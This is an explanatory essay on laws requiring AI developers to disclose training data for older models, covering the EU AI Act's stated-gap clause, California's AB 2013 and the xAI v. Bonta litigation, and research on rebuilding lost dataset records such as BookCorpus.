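The Commission expected that some providers would be unable to complete the template for old models. Paragraph 33 of its notice lets a provider leave out parts of the information under four conditions:

1. The provider put the model on the EU market before August 2, 2025.
2. It has made its best efforts to supply the information.
3. The information is not available, or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden.
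4. The summary clearly states each gap and justifies it.

The clause covers only "parts of the information", so a blank summary would not be enough. The notice does not define best efforts or disproportionate burden. It also does not require the provider to describe where it looked, say when the records disappeared or estimate the missing information, and it does not limit how long a gap can remain.

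REACH penalized a company that caused a gap by withholding a study, but the Commission's clause applies equally whether the provider lost the record or never received it from a supplier.

The Act itself contains no such clause. Article 111 requires providers to take the necessary steps to comply by the deadline. A copyright holder could argue in court that the Commission has no power to excuse a provider from part of a duty that the legislators imposed. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, is unlikely to fine a provider for following the notice.

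### Retraining and removing data

The European Commission's guidelines for providers cover data that should not have been in the training corpus. Providers of models released before August 2025 do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" data, if this is impossible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify such cases in its summary and in its copyright policy, which sets out how it complies with EU copyright law.

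Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft guidelines with the final ones and describes this as relief where retraining or unlearning is not feasible. It says the final text is more explicit about what providers of old models must do. The relief makes sense because retraining a large model can cost many millions and unlearning is unreliable.

The three situations don't clearly cover a provider that has excellent records of which books it copied without permission and a model small enough to retrain at moderate cost. The summary requirement covers only disclosure, so the answer depends on copyright law. Unlike a provider that kept no list of its books, this one can't rely on the second situation. The guidelines are not legally binding, though the European Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

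### A chain of three models

Many models are built from other models, and information about their training data can be lost at each step. Suppose one company released model A in Europe in 2024, with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) and 7 trillion tokens of training text. The text came partly from a public web dataset and partly from the company's own crawl, but the company has deleted the list of addresses it crawled. In January 2026, a second company fine-tuned model A (trained it a little further) on 200,000 call-centre conversations and released the result as model B. In November 2026, a third company trained model C from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, including many answers generated by model B.

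The first company has until August 2027 to publish a summary of model A. It will tick the middle size range, name the public web dataset and describe its crawler as well as it can. It will state that the list of domains is missing and explain that it no longer has the addresses.

Whether the second company must publish anything depends on how much it changed the model. The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A common estimate of training computation is

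6 × parameters × tokens,

counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Model A took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is about 10²³. At 1,000 tokens each, the conversations add up to 200 million tokens, and fine-tuning on them took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the second company would have needed about 2.3 trillion tokens. It therefore has no summary to publish, and nobody has to tell the public about the call-centre conversations.

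The third company trained a new model after the cut-off, so its summary was due on release. The summary must describe the company's own data and name model B as a source of synthetic text. It would link to model B's summary if one existed.

| Model | Summary | What the public learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, released in 2024 | Due by August 2, 2027 | Size range, public dataset, crawler | The crawled websites |
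| B, fine-tuned from A | Not required | Nothing | The conversations, and the fact that B came from A |
| C, trained partly on B's answers | Due on release | Its own data, and B's name | Everything that shaped B |

The third company could fill in every box honestly without telling readers that model A's unknown websites had influenced model C. Readers could trace that influence only through model A's name, which no rule in this chain requires anyone to publish. If the second company had passed the threshold, its summary would have had to name model A and describe the conversations, though not model A's corpus. A reader could then have traced model C back to model A and found the stated gap.

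Model C could also have fallen outside the rules if it had been smaller. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose only if training it took more than 10²³ operations. Training model C, which has 7 billion parameters, took about 1.3 × 10²³. With 1 billion parameters, it would have taken about 1.8 × 10²², and the computation used to train models A and B would not have counted toward the threshold. The third company would probably not have had to publish a summary.

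It makes sense to limit what a company must report when it modifies another company's model, because it cannot describe training data it never saw. A month before the deadline for new models, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that it would be "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak while the original model still enjoyed its grace period. The law firm wanted every model derived from an old one to share that grace period. The Commission instead permanently exempted small modifications and limited the duties for large ones to the new data.

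The threshold addresses the complaint about minor tweaks, but it exempts too many modified models. The Commission says that few modifications may currently reach it. A company knows which model it started from, so requiring it to name the base of every modified model would take almost no effort and would preserve the link between each model and its base.

### Whether the clause rewards poor records

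If two companies released similar models in 2024, the one that kept a complete log of its crawl must now publish hundreds of thousands of domain names, which copyright lawyers will search for their clients' websites. The other, which kept no records, only has to write a paragraph explaining why. The company that kept records faces more work and probably more lawsuits. Critics of grandfathering in environmental law objected to the same problem.

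The usual reply is that a fine in 2027 cannot recover records, such as the addresses of web pages, that an engineer did not save in 2021. The company would have to withdraw the model or guess what the records contained. Withdrawal would do little good if thousands of people had already downloaded the model, and a made-up list would be worse than an acknowledged gap because readers would rely on it.

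This reply is convincing for information that never existed or disappeared long ago. But the clause also lets a provider withhold information that still exists if retrieving it would cost too much, and an order could get that information produced. The AI Office should at least ask what the retrieval would cost and who would use the result. A provider that made a large profit from a model can reasonably spend more on searching old backups than a university that released its model for free.

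The reply also doesn't excuse recent losses of records. Providers have known since the Act came into force on August 1, 2024 that they would have to summarise their training data. A company that deleted its crawl logs in 2021 to save disk space broke no documentation rule, but one that deleted them in 2026 would have destroyed information it knew the law required. The notice doesn't distinguish between these cases, but the words "best efforts" allow the AI Office to do so. It could ask each provider when and why it lost the records, and refuse to accept gaps that arose after August 2024.

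The objection that the clause harms future record-keeping is overstated, because the clause covers only models released before August 2025. A developer that keeps poor records today gains nothing from it when releasing its next model. The clause would encourage poor record-keeping only if developers expected the next documentation law to include a similar one, which is a reason for legislators not to include such clauses routinely.

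A bigger risk is that providers will falsely claim their records are unavailable. A provider facing copyright suits has a motive to do this, and the AI Office does not check training data work by work. But the Office can demand internal documents. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so a former employee who remembers where the logs are could contradict the company.

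### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

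The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative before August and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to have their documentation ready. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the letters went to more than thirty providers and that one set of questions, on copyright and transparency, was aimed especially at companies that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. Safety also takes up the office's time. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

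The number of summaries has grown quickly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* reports that an exhaustive search had found only five by January 12, 2026, none of them from a major provider. The same researchers run the Dublin tracker, which listed 39 by early August and 80 by December. They count another 46 models that should have a summary but don't seem to. Some of the growth reflects new releases, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines helped.

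Most of the summaries are vague. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave them mostly C grades for transparency and grades between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which edition, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. Some wrote that they "may use" a certain filter, which leaves unclear whether they did. OpenAI had published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another.

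Most of these models were new, so their providers should have had the records and could not use the stated-gap clause. Lost records are therefore not the main reason for blank entries. Blank entries also weaken the clause in practice, because a provider of an old model that honestly states a gap will look worse than a competitor that leaves the same entry blank, unless the AI Office pursues unexplained omissions first.

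Gaps will also be hard to compare because each provider publishes its AI Act summary on its own website, whereas companies under REACH sent their dossiers to one agency. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent dataset of archived summaries, notes that no single registry exists. The Dublin researchers found some summaries only by accident.

A few providers have published summaries for older models months before they had to. Microsoft has published about a dozen, going back to Phi-1, a small model from 2023. The AI Accountability Lab has graded only one of these so far, the summary for Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024. It received a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the lowest result of all 64 graded summaries. Pleias, a French developer, received an A and an A+ for Pleias 1.0, which was also released before the cut-off. SmolLM3, which Hugging Face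 released just weeks before the cut-off, received a B+ for both.

Three graded summaries are too few to show how well providers will document old models in general, but Pleias 1.0 shows that a provider can document one well. It is a favourable case, though, because providers that publish early probably have better records than those that wait. The tracker lists no summary for any model that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta released before August 2, 2025. Those companies may retire many of these models before the 2027 deadline, and neither Article 111 nor the Commission's notice specifies whether a retired model still needs a summary.

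## California's disclosure law, which reaches back to 2022

California's AB 2013, which the governor signed on September 28, 2024, gave developers until January 1, 2026 to publish information about the training data of generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022. The same deadline applied to a chatbot released in early 2022 and one released in December 2025. The EU, by contrast, gave providers of old models two extra years.

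According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), legislators wanted consumers to be able to compare competing systems and decide how much to trust them.

### Who must disclose, and what

The law covers generative AI systems and services that Californians can use, whether free or paid. A developer is any person or organisation that builds such a system for public use or substantially modifies one (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, and fine-tuning can be enough. The law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify another firm's model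 to check whether they are covered.

This definition includes many companies that the EU AI Act leaves out. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model on call-centre conversations usually doesn't have to publish anything in the EU. In California, it would have to describe the conversations if the fine-tuning materially changed the model and the company offered the result to the public. It probably wouldn't have to describe the original training corpus, since the law covers data "used by the developer".

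The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems built for defence or national security and available only to a federal entity.

Everyone else must post a "high-level summary" on their own website. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 3111*, lists twelve topics the summary must cover. The table shows these topics beside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

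| Topic | OpenAI's answer for all its systems |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents, or public domain | Some may be under copyright, some is in the public domain |
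| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some comes through partnerships with third parties |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reason | A variety of techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use in development | 2021 |
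| Synthetic data | Yes |

A developer can make most of the disclosures California requires about an old system without detailed records. Someone at the company probably remembers whether it bought data or used synthetic text. Dataset sizes and dates are harder to provide, but the law allows general ranges for size and, unlike the EU template, doesn't require a list of crawled websites.

However, the law has no equivalent of the EU's stated-gap clause. It does not expressly allow a developer that no longer knows when it first used a dataset to leave the date out and explain why. The developer's easiest option is to write something vague, which hides the gap from readers.

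AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, a general state law on unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor the disclosures.

### Systems that are no longer offered

Section 3111 has no rule for systems that a developer has withdrawn. Developers must post the documentation "on or before January 1, 2026, and before each time thereafter" that a covered system "is made publicly available to Californians for use". Lawyers and analysts have interpreted this differently. Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* takes it to include any generative AI service that has been available in California since the start of 2022. Tech Policy Press' *California Generative Artificial Intelligence*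 (2024) describes the law as applying to "all current and future" systems.

The narrower reading fits the words better, because the duty depends on making a system available and the verb is in the present tense. It also fits the law's purpose, since consumers don't need to compare systems they can no longer use. On this reading, a developer did not have to publish documentation for a chatbot it launched in 2022 and shut down in 2024. A developer whose chatbot was still running on January 1, 2026 did have to publish it, even if it planned to shut the chatbot down in March. The section does not specify how long the documentation must stay online after a shutdown.

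If a developer shuts down a product but trained a later system on the same data, it still has to describe that data for the later system. A developer that has released a model's weights can't withdraw the model, because anyone who downloaded the weights can still use them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for example, published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024.

Systems released before 2022 are exempt unless someone has released a substantial modification since then. In that case, the developer must describe the data used to train the system, which seems to include the original training data as well as any new data.

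Federal bills have also addressed training data, mainly to protect copyright holders. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a 2024 House bill that did not pass, would have given developers of systems already released 30 days after it took effect to report the copyrighted works they had used. The TRAIN Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would also require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted works, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

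### What the companies published

OpenAI's statement has fewer than 300 words and names no model, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI trained a 2023 model and a 2026 model on different data. OpenAI wrote that it first used its datasets in 2021, but it had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably applies only to systems covered by the law.

OpenAI can document its models separately when a law requires it. For the EU, it published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) in July and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) in September, although the GPT-6 Astra summary also applies to later releases of that model.

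Anthropic published a California disclosure at about the same time as OpenAI. PYMNTS reports in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that both companies described their data in broad terms without detailing specific datasets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) judged OpenAI's disclosure particularly general.

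xAI posted its disclosure on December 30, 2025, one day after suing to block the law. It names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI describes it as a precaution that reveals no trade secrets. A smaller developer followed the statute's structure more closely: Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the required topics under numbered headings, but for all of the company's language models together.

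The statute seems to require something more specific than a shared statement for all of OpenAI's systems. Before each release, a developer must post documentation about the data used to train that system. Consumers can't use a shared statement to compare OpenAI's products with each other, let alone with a competitor's. A shared statement also makes the law's reach back to 2022 nearly pointless, because readers learn nothing new when OpenAI adds an old system to a statement that names no systems.

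Vague disclosures may become the norm. Goodwin says many developers had been waiting to see what the largest companies would publish, and expects them to follow those examples. The attorney general could demand more, but Sokhansanj notes that by January 2026 the office had not issued guidance or started any enforcement.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked a federal court in California to suspend enforcement while the case went on.

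xAI's main argument is that the law takes its property. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it, and trade secrets can count as property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says its trade secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It argues that a competitor who learned of an unusual source could collect the same data. To show that it protects this information, xAI describes its confidentiality agreements and its limits on which employees can open which datasets.

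xAI also claims that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would have to show a compelling purpose and a rule tightly fitted to it. Consumers, it argues, care about how well a model performs, and only competitors have the expertise to make use of facts about datasets. xAI cites the reach back to 2022 as evidence, since a law meant to help people choose a model would have little reason to cover models that they no longer regularly use.

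Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to follow. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. PPC Land reports that he let xAI sue, because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims:

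- On trade secrets, xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or of an unusual size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had even acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap.
- On speech, the judge thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they inform people about a product they might use. He therefore applied a less demanding test, under which the state must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, which was not enough for an injunction.
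- On vagueness, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He left open how the law applies to systems that contain another company's model, since xAI had not alleged that it offered any.

The judge's doubt about the trade secrets seems fair, because xAI could have told the court what was unusual about its data without revealing those details to competitors. Courts can let a company file sensitive details under seal, and xAI cites court orders that protected training data in other AI cases.

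xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for the time being, and the district court has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Developers must comply in the meantime.

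### What the Supreme Court decided in Monsanto

The most important precedent on trade secrets and retroactive disclosure is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about pesticides. To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with EPA and submit safety studies. EPA then used those studies to assess competitors' similar products and could publish some of the results. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets without compensation.

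The Court agreed that trade secrets could be property. Whether the government had taken them depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each study. Congress had changed the pesticide law twice, so the Court divided the studies into three periods.

| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the pesticide law provided | The Court's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
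| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA would protect material marked as a trade secret | Possibly a taking, for which Monsanto could seek compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | EPA could disclose safety data and, under set conditions, use it to assess competitors' products | No taking |

When Monsanto submitted its latest studies, it knew the terms and could decide whether selling the pesticide was worth the disclosure. When it submitted the earliest ones, it had no promise of secrecy to rely on. A general criminal statute already barred federal officials from leaking trade secrets, but the Court held that the statute did not guarantee secrecy to companies that submitted data. Only the studies from the middle period came with an explicit promise, which Congress later broke.

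Even then, the Court refused to block the law, because Monsanto could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. xAI wants an injunction, arguing that the state may not enforce AB 2013 because the law provides no means of compensation. If a court found that xAI could sue California for payment in some other way, the company might win its takings claim and still have to publish.

### Data from before and after September 2024

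xAI began developing models in March 2023. It first released Grok-1 in November 2023 and released Grok-2 in August 2024. California legislators introduced AB 2013 on January 31, 2024, and the governor signed it that September. Grok-3 and Grok-4 followed in February and July 2025.

The takings claim is strongest for Grok-1, because xAI gathered the training data and released the model before the bill existed. When Grok-2 came out, the bill had been public for months but might still have failed. Sokhansanj notes that a takings claim could be stronger when a law covers models released before its enactment than when developers knew about the rule in advance.

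The data for these two models may resemble either Monsanto's studies from before 1972 or those from the middle period. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives reasons for the earlier comparison. There was no long tradition of shielding high-level summaries of AI training data from regulation, and a company entering a new industry in 2023 could not reasonably assume that regulators would leave it alone. California already required other disclosures, including about the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware. The state had general trade-secret law in 2023, but a general statute had not been enough to protect Monsanto's earlier studies.

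xAI can reply that Monsanto chose to give its studies to the government, while xAI kept its information to itself. California had promised nothing about training data, but nor had xAI handed the state anything that needed a promise. Its secrets were safe under existing law until the state passed a new one. This is a real difference from the pesticide case, and it makes the outcome for Grok-1 hard to predict.

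xAI also cites *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners who had worked for it decades earlier. Four of the justices considered this a taking. That law imposed a large and unexpected bill for the distant past, whereas AB 2013 asks for a short description of work that xAI began less than three years before the deadline. Other developers have older data. OpenAI's goes back to about 2018, but OpenAI published its statement and did not sue.

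California should find it easier to defend applying the law to Grok-3 and Grok-4. xAI released them after the governor had signed the law, so it knew that offering them to Californians would require a disclosure. Monsanto was in a similar position after 1978.

Some of the data used to train these later models may be older than the law. Suppose xAI licensed an archive in 2023 and used it for both Grok-1 and Grok-4. Sokhansanj describes the test as what the owner could expect when it developed the information, which would favour xAI because it paid for the archive before the law existed. But the Court in Monsanto sorted the studies by when the company submitted them, regardless of when it had carried them out. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the submission date is the model's release date, when the developer accepts the conditions of the market. By that measure, xAI would have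 to disclose the archive as a source for Grok-4.

An exemption for older models might give developers little protection. If a court excused xAI from describing Grok-1, competitors could still learn about an archive used for both models from the documentation for Grok-4. The exemption would protect only the sources that xAI had stopped using, which would probably interest competitors less.

Whether the law covers withdrawn systems also affects its constitutionality. California can argue that AB 2013 only sets a condition for doing business in the state, which a company can decline by staying out. Hattingh considers this argument much weaker for services already released, because their developers can no longer opt out. That is true if the law covers everything released since 2022. If it covers only systems still on offer, developers had 15 months between the signing and the deadline to withdraw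 a system and avoid having to disclose anything about it. California therefore has a good reason to adopt the narrower reading, although that reading would not help with Grok-1's weights, which people have already downloaded.

xAI's other complaint about the reach back is cost. It told the court that finding and summarising information about its datasets becomes more expensive "the older the model". This is probably true, and it resembles Shavell's point that refitting an old factory costs more than equipping a new one. But the cost depends on how much detail the state requires. If a statement like OpenAI's is enough, the cost is small at any age.

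### Whether a high-level summary reveals a secret

California's main answer to the takings claim is that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. For example, Hattingh says that if xAI has invented a new way of filtering data, it can state that it filters its data without explaining how. Hattingh adds that if xAI's summary were as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it would be highly unusual for that level of detail to count as a trade secret.

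In its reply to the Ninth Circuit, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. That is plausible if xAI had to name an archive, but hardly plausible if it could write only "publicly available data". If the attorney general accepted OpenAI's statement as sufficient, xAI would have to explain why a similar statement would harm xAI when it had not harmed its competitors.

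But California's answer makes the law harder to defend under the First Amendment. The state must show that requiring the summaries directly advances a substantial interest, and more general summaries give consumers less information. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen the trade-secret claim. Neither the statute nor any official guidance published by January 2026 defines a level of detail that would inform the public without exposing anything valuable.

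Supporters of the law think that level exists. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and gives examples of people who would use it, such as parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data contained child sexual abuse material. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. Hattingh adds that outsiders could use the information to look for biases or check whether a model had seen the test questions during training. Most of these uses require more detail than OpenAI gave.

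A case that xAI cites also complicates the comparison with ingredient labels. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's added ingredients by quantity, which the state could then publish. Such a list could help a competitor copy a cigarette. But AB 2013 does not require proportions or a list of individual works.

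European law may weaken xAI's claim further. A developer that offers the same model in the EU must publish a summary there too, including the names of its large public datasets and many of the websites it crawled. Facts published there can't be secrets in California. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, so xAI could still argue that its older sources are secret for now.

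The legislature could also have let companies withhold genuine secrets. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53, a later California law on AI safety, allows developers to remove trade secrets from what they publish. A similar clause in AB 2013 would have answered much of the takings claim. Someone would also have had to check what companies removed, and EPA had too few staff to do such checks under TSCA.

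## Rebuilding a lost record: BookCorpus, later audits and tests on finished models

xAI told the California court that the older a model is, the more it costs to describe its training data. Several groups of researchers have tried to document old datasets without their makers' records, and others have tried to work out from a finished model what its developer trained it on. Their results give lawmakers some idea of what they can reasonably demand.

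One of the most thorough attempts to rebuild a dataset's lost record concerns BookCorpus, a collection of free ebooks. Researchers at the University of Toronto and MIT gathered it to train software that matched lines of film dialogue with sentences in the corresponding book. They presented it in December 2015 with a short paragraph of description and six summary statistics. Developers have since used it to train more than thirty influential language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's early GPT models.

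### The BookCorpus datasheet

In 2021 Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent worked through every standard datasheet question for BookCorpus in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*. They had three sources:

- The original files. The Toronto page by then told visitors to collect their own copy from Smashwords, the ebook site the books came from. But the files were still on the server, and Bandy and Vincent downloaded them through a security hole, which they reported.
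- BookCorpusOpen, a 2020 replica with 17,868 books from the same site.
- Their own list of 411,826 books on Smashwords in April 2021, with details such as genre and price but no text.

Bandy and Vincent first checked that the files were genuine. The sentence files contained 984,846,357 words and 74,004,228 sentences, which matched the published figures exactly. But the separate book files were more than 170 million words short, and 98 of them were empty. They could not fully explain the difference or establish whether Google and OpenAI had used the same version.

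BookCorpus's 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books. The other files were extra copies of 2,930 of those books, six of which appeared five times. The collectors had sorted the books into 16 genre folders, so a novel listed under both romance and fantasy probably ended up in both folders. Researchers had cited the figure of 11,038 for years, although anyone with the files could have found the duplicates in an afternoon.

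BookCorpus never had a licence of its own, but many of the books contained one. Bandy and Vincent searched for common phrases and found 788 occurrences of a notice asking readers who hadn't bought the book to return to Smashwords and buy a copy. Another notice, that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes", occurred 111 times. They also matched 2,680 of the books to current listings and found that 406 were no longer free. An author who had started charging for a book had no way to withdraw the free copy from the dataset.

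Romance made up 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 18% of the replica and 16% of the Smashwords list. The comparison is rough because the BookCorpus figure includes duplicates and the Smashwords list leaves out adult erotica, which the site hides by default. The datasheet puts the number of authors at about 3,490, but the calculation uses 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct result is about 3,200.

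Bandy and Vincent had to write "unknown" for who collected the books, when they did so, how they were paid, and whether anyone had kept the raw downloads. They found neither the original download program nor the cleaning software. The collectors said they had kept only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, so those files were probably truncated.

Writers whose books were in BookCorpus had not consented to their use, and most of the evidence for this came from outside the dataset. In 2016 a reporter for *The Guardian* contacted some of these writers, one of whom said "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

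Luck made BookCorpus easier to document. All the books came from one website that still existed, the files had survived by accident, and the original paper gave exact totals to check them against. A corpus of filtered web pages from millions of sites has none of these advantages. But analysing the BookCorpus files took little more than standard software. For a provider that still has its old files, the "best efforts" that the EU expects could reasonably include counting duplicates and searching for licence notices.

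### Auditing 1,858 datasets

A datasheet for one collection takes a lot of work, so other researchers have checked fewer facts about many more datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, which developers use mainly for fine-tuning.

Legal experts helped to design the licence check. For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence claim on GitHub, Hugging Face, the research index Papers with Code and in the accompanying paper. The annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself, as opposed to the code published with it. If there were several, the strictest one counted. The team compared the results with what each site displayed:

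| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence shown | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Same category of permitted use as the audit found | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| More permissive than the audit found | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The last row should be read with care because a blank counts as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. The audit's counts for Hugging Face better show the risk to a developer. The site labelled 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The annotators agreed on 176 of these, found no data licence for 164, and found that the creators of the other 122 had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. A developer who relied on the label would have broken the creators' terms about one time in four.

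The team thinks many errors arose because contributors applied the code's licence to the data. Part of the count also depends on a legal judgment, because Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competitors as a non-commercial licence. They acknowledge that OpenAI's terms may not bind someone who got the data from a third party.

The team manually reduced the share of datasets without a known licence from about 70% to about 30%. Most of the missing licences therefore existed somewhere. Fabris and colleagues call this kind of documentation debt sparsity. Nobody can tell whether the creators of the remaining 30% meant to impose no conditions or forgot to state any. The annotators also read about 500 papers to trace where the text came from, but 7% of the datasets still included web pages that their creators had never identified. The only evidence they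 could record of the text's age was the dataset's publication date, which is the latest the text could have been collected.

Even a correct licence label may not be enough. A label such as "MIT" only names the licence, and its permissions and conditions become unclear if a repository leaves out the full text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checks for missing licence texts along 124,278 chains that lead from a dataset through a model to an application.

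### What dataset pages leave out

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published at a 2023 conference, looked beyond licences. It checked whether the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets on each of four sites contained each piece of information that a good datasheet should have.

| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 95% |
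| What the items are | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the data was collected | 53% |
| When it was collected | 19% |
| Who collected it and how they were paid | 8% |
| Whether the people in it consented | 5% of the 38 datasets about people |
| Ethics review | 1% |

The study covered only the download page, so some of the missing facts may be in a paper. Even so, as with BookCorpus, the documentation often covers the contents but rarely how the data was collected.

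Site design also affected whether datasets had a licence listed. Every dataset on OpenML and the UCI repository did, because those sites have a field for it, compared with only 48% on Hugging Face. A template required by law may similarly get more information recorded for new datasets, but for an old one somebody first has to find that information.

### Using language models to fill the gaps

Reading papers by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets*, used two language models to extract datasheet answers from 12 scientific papers, each describing a dataset. Software found the relevant passages and prompted the model to answer only from those. The researchers then compared the output with their own answers.

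GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, 69%. Both did much worse on provenance:

| Question | GPT-3.5 correct | Flan-UL2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 100% | 100% |
| Purpose | 91% | 92% |
| Sources and equipment | 50% | 42% |
| Place and time of collection | 42% | 42% |
| Licence | 8% | 25% |

On licences, GPT-3.5 was right for one paper out of 12, and for five it gave answers that the document did not support. It often gave the paper's licence as the dataset's. The models also gave the authors' university as the place of data collection and the publication date as the time of collection.

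Both models are now several generations old, and twelve papers is a small sample. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but even a model that made none could find only what somebody wrote down. Wrong answers about licences are worse than blanks because they make the record look complete.

Other systems describe a dataset from its contents. *AutoDDG* (2025) summarises a table's data and has a language model turn the summary into a readable description, mainly to help people find the dataset in a search. *Less Is More?* (2026) finds that giving the model more context about the dataset can make the description worse. These tools could produce the composition part of a datasheet for thousands of old datasets, but they have no access to the collection history unless someone supplies it.

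### A searchable fingerprint

A developer may still have its corpus but be unable to publish it for legal reasons. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes publishing a fingerprint of the corpus instead. The paper's software splits the corpus into 50-character pieces, converts each piece into a short code that is hard to turn back into text, and stores the codes in a compact structure called a Bloom filter.

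The software checks a passage by computing the codes for every 50-character stretch in it and looking for matches. Any passage of at least 99 characters that also appears in the corpus must include one complete stored piece, so the software will find it. Each lookup has about a one in 1,000 chance of a false match, but a long run of false matches is extremely unlikely.

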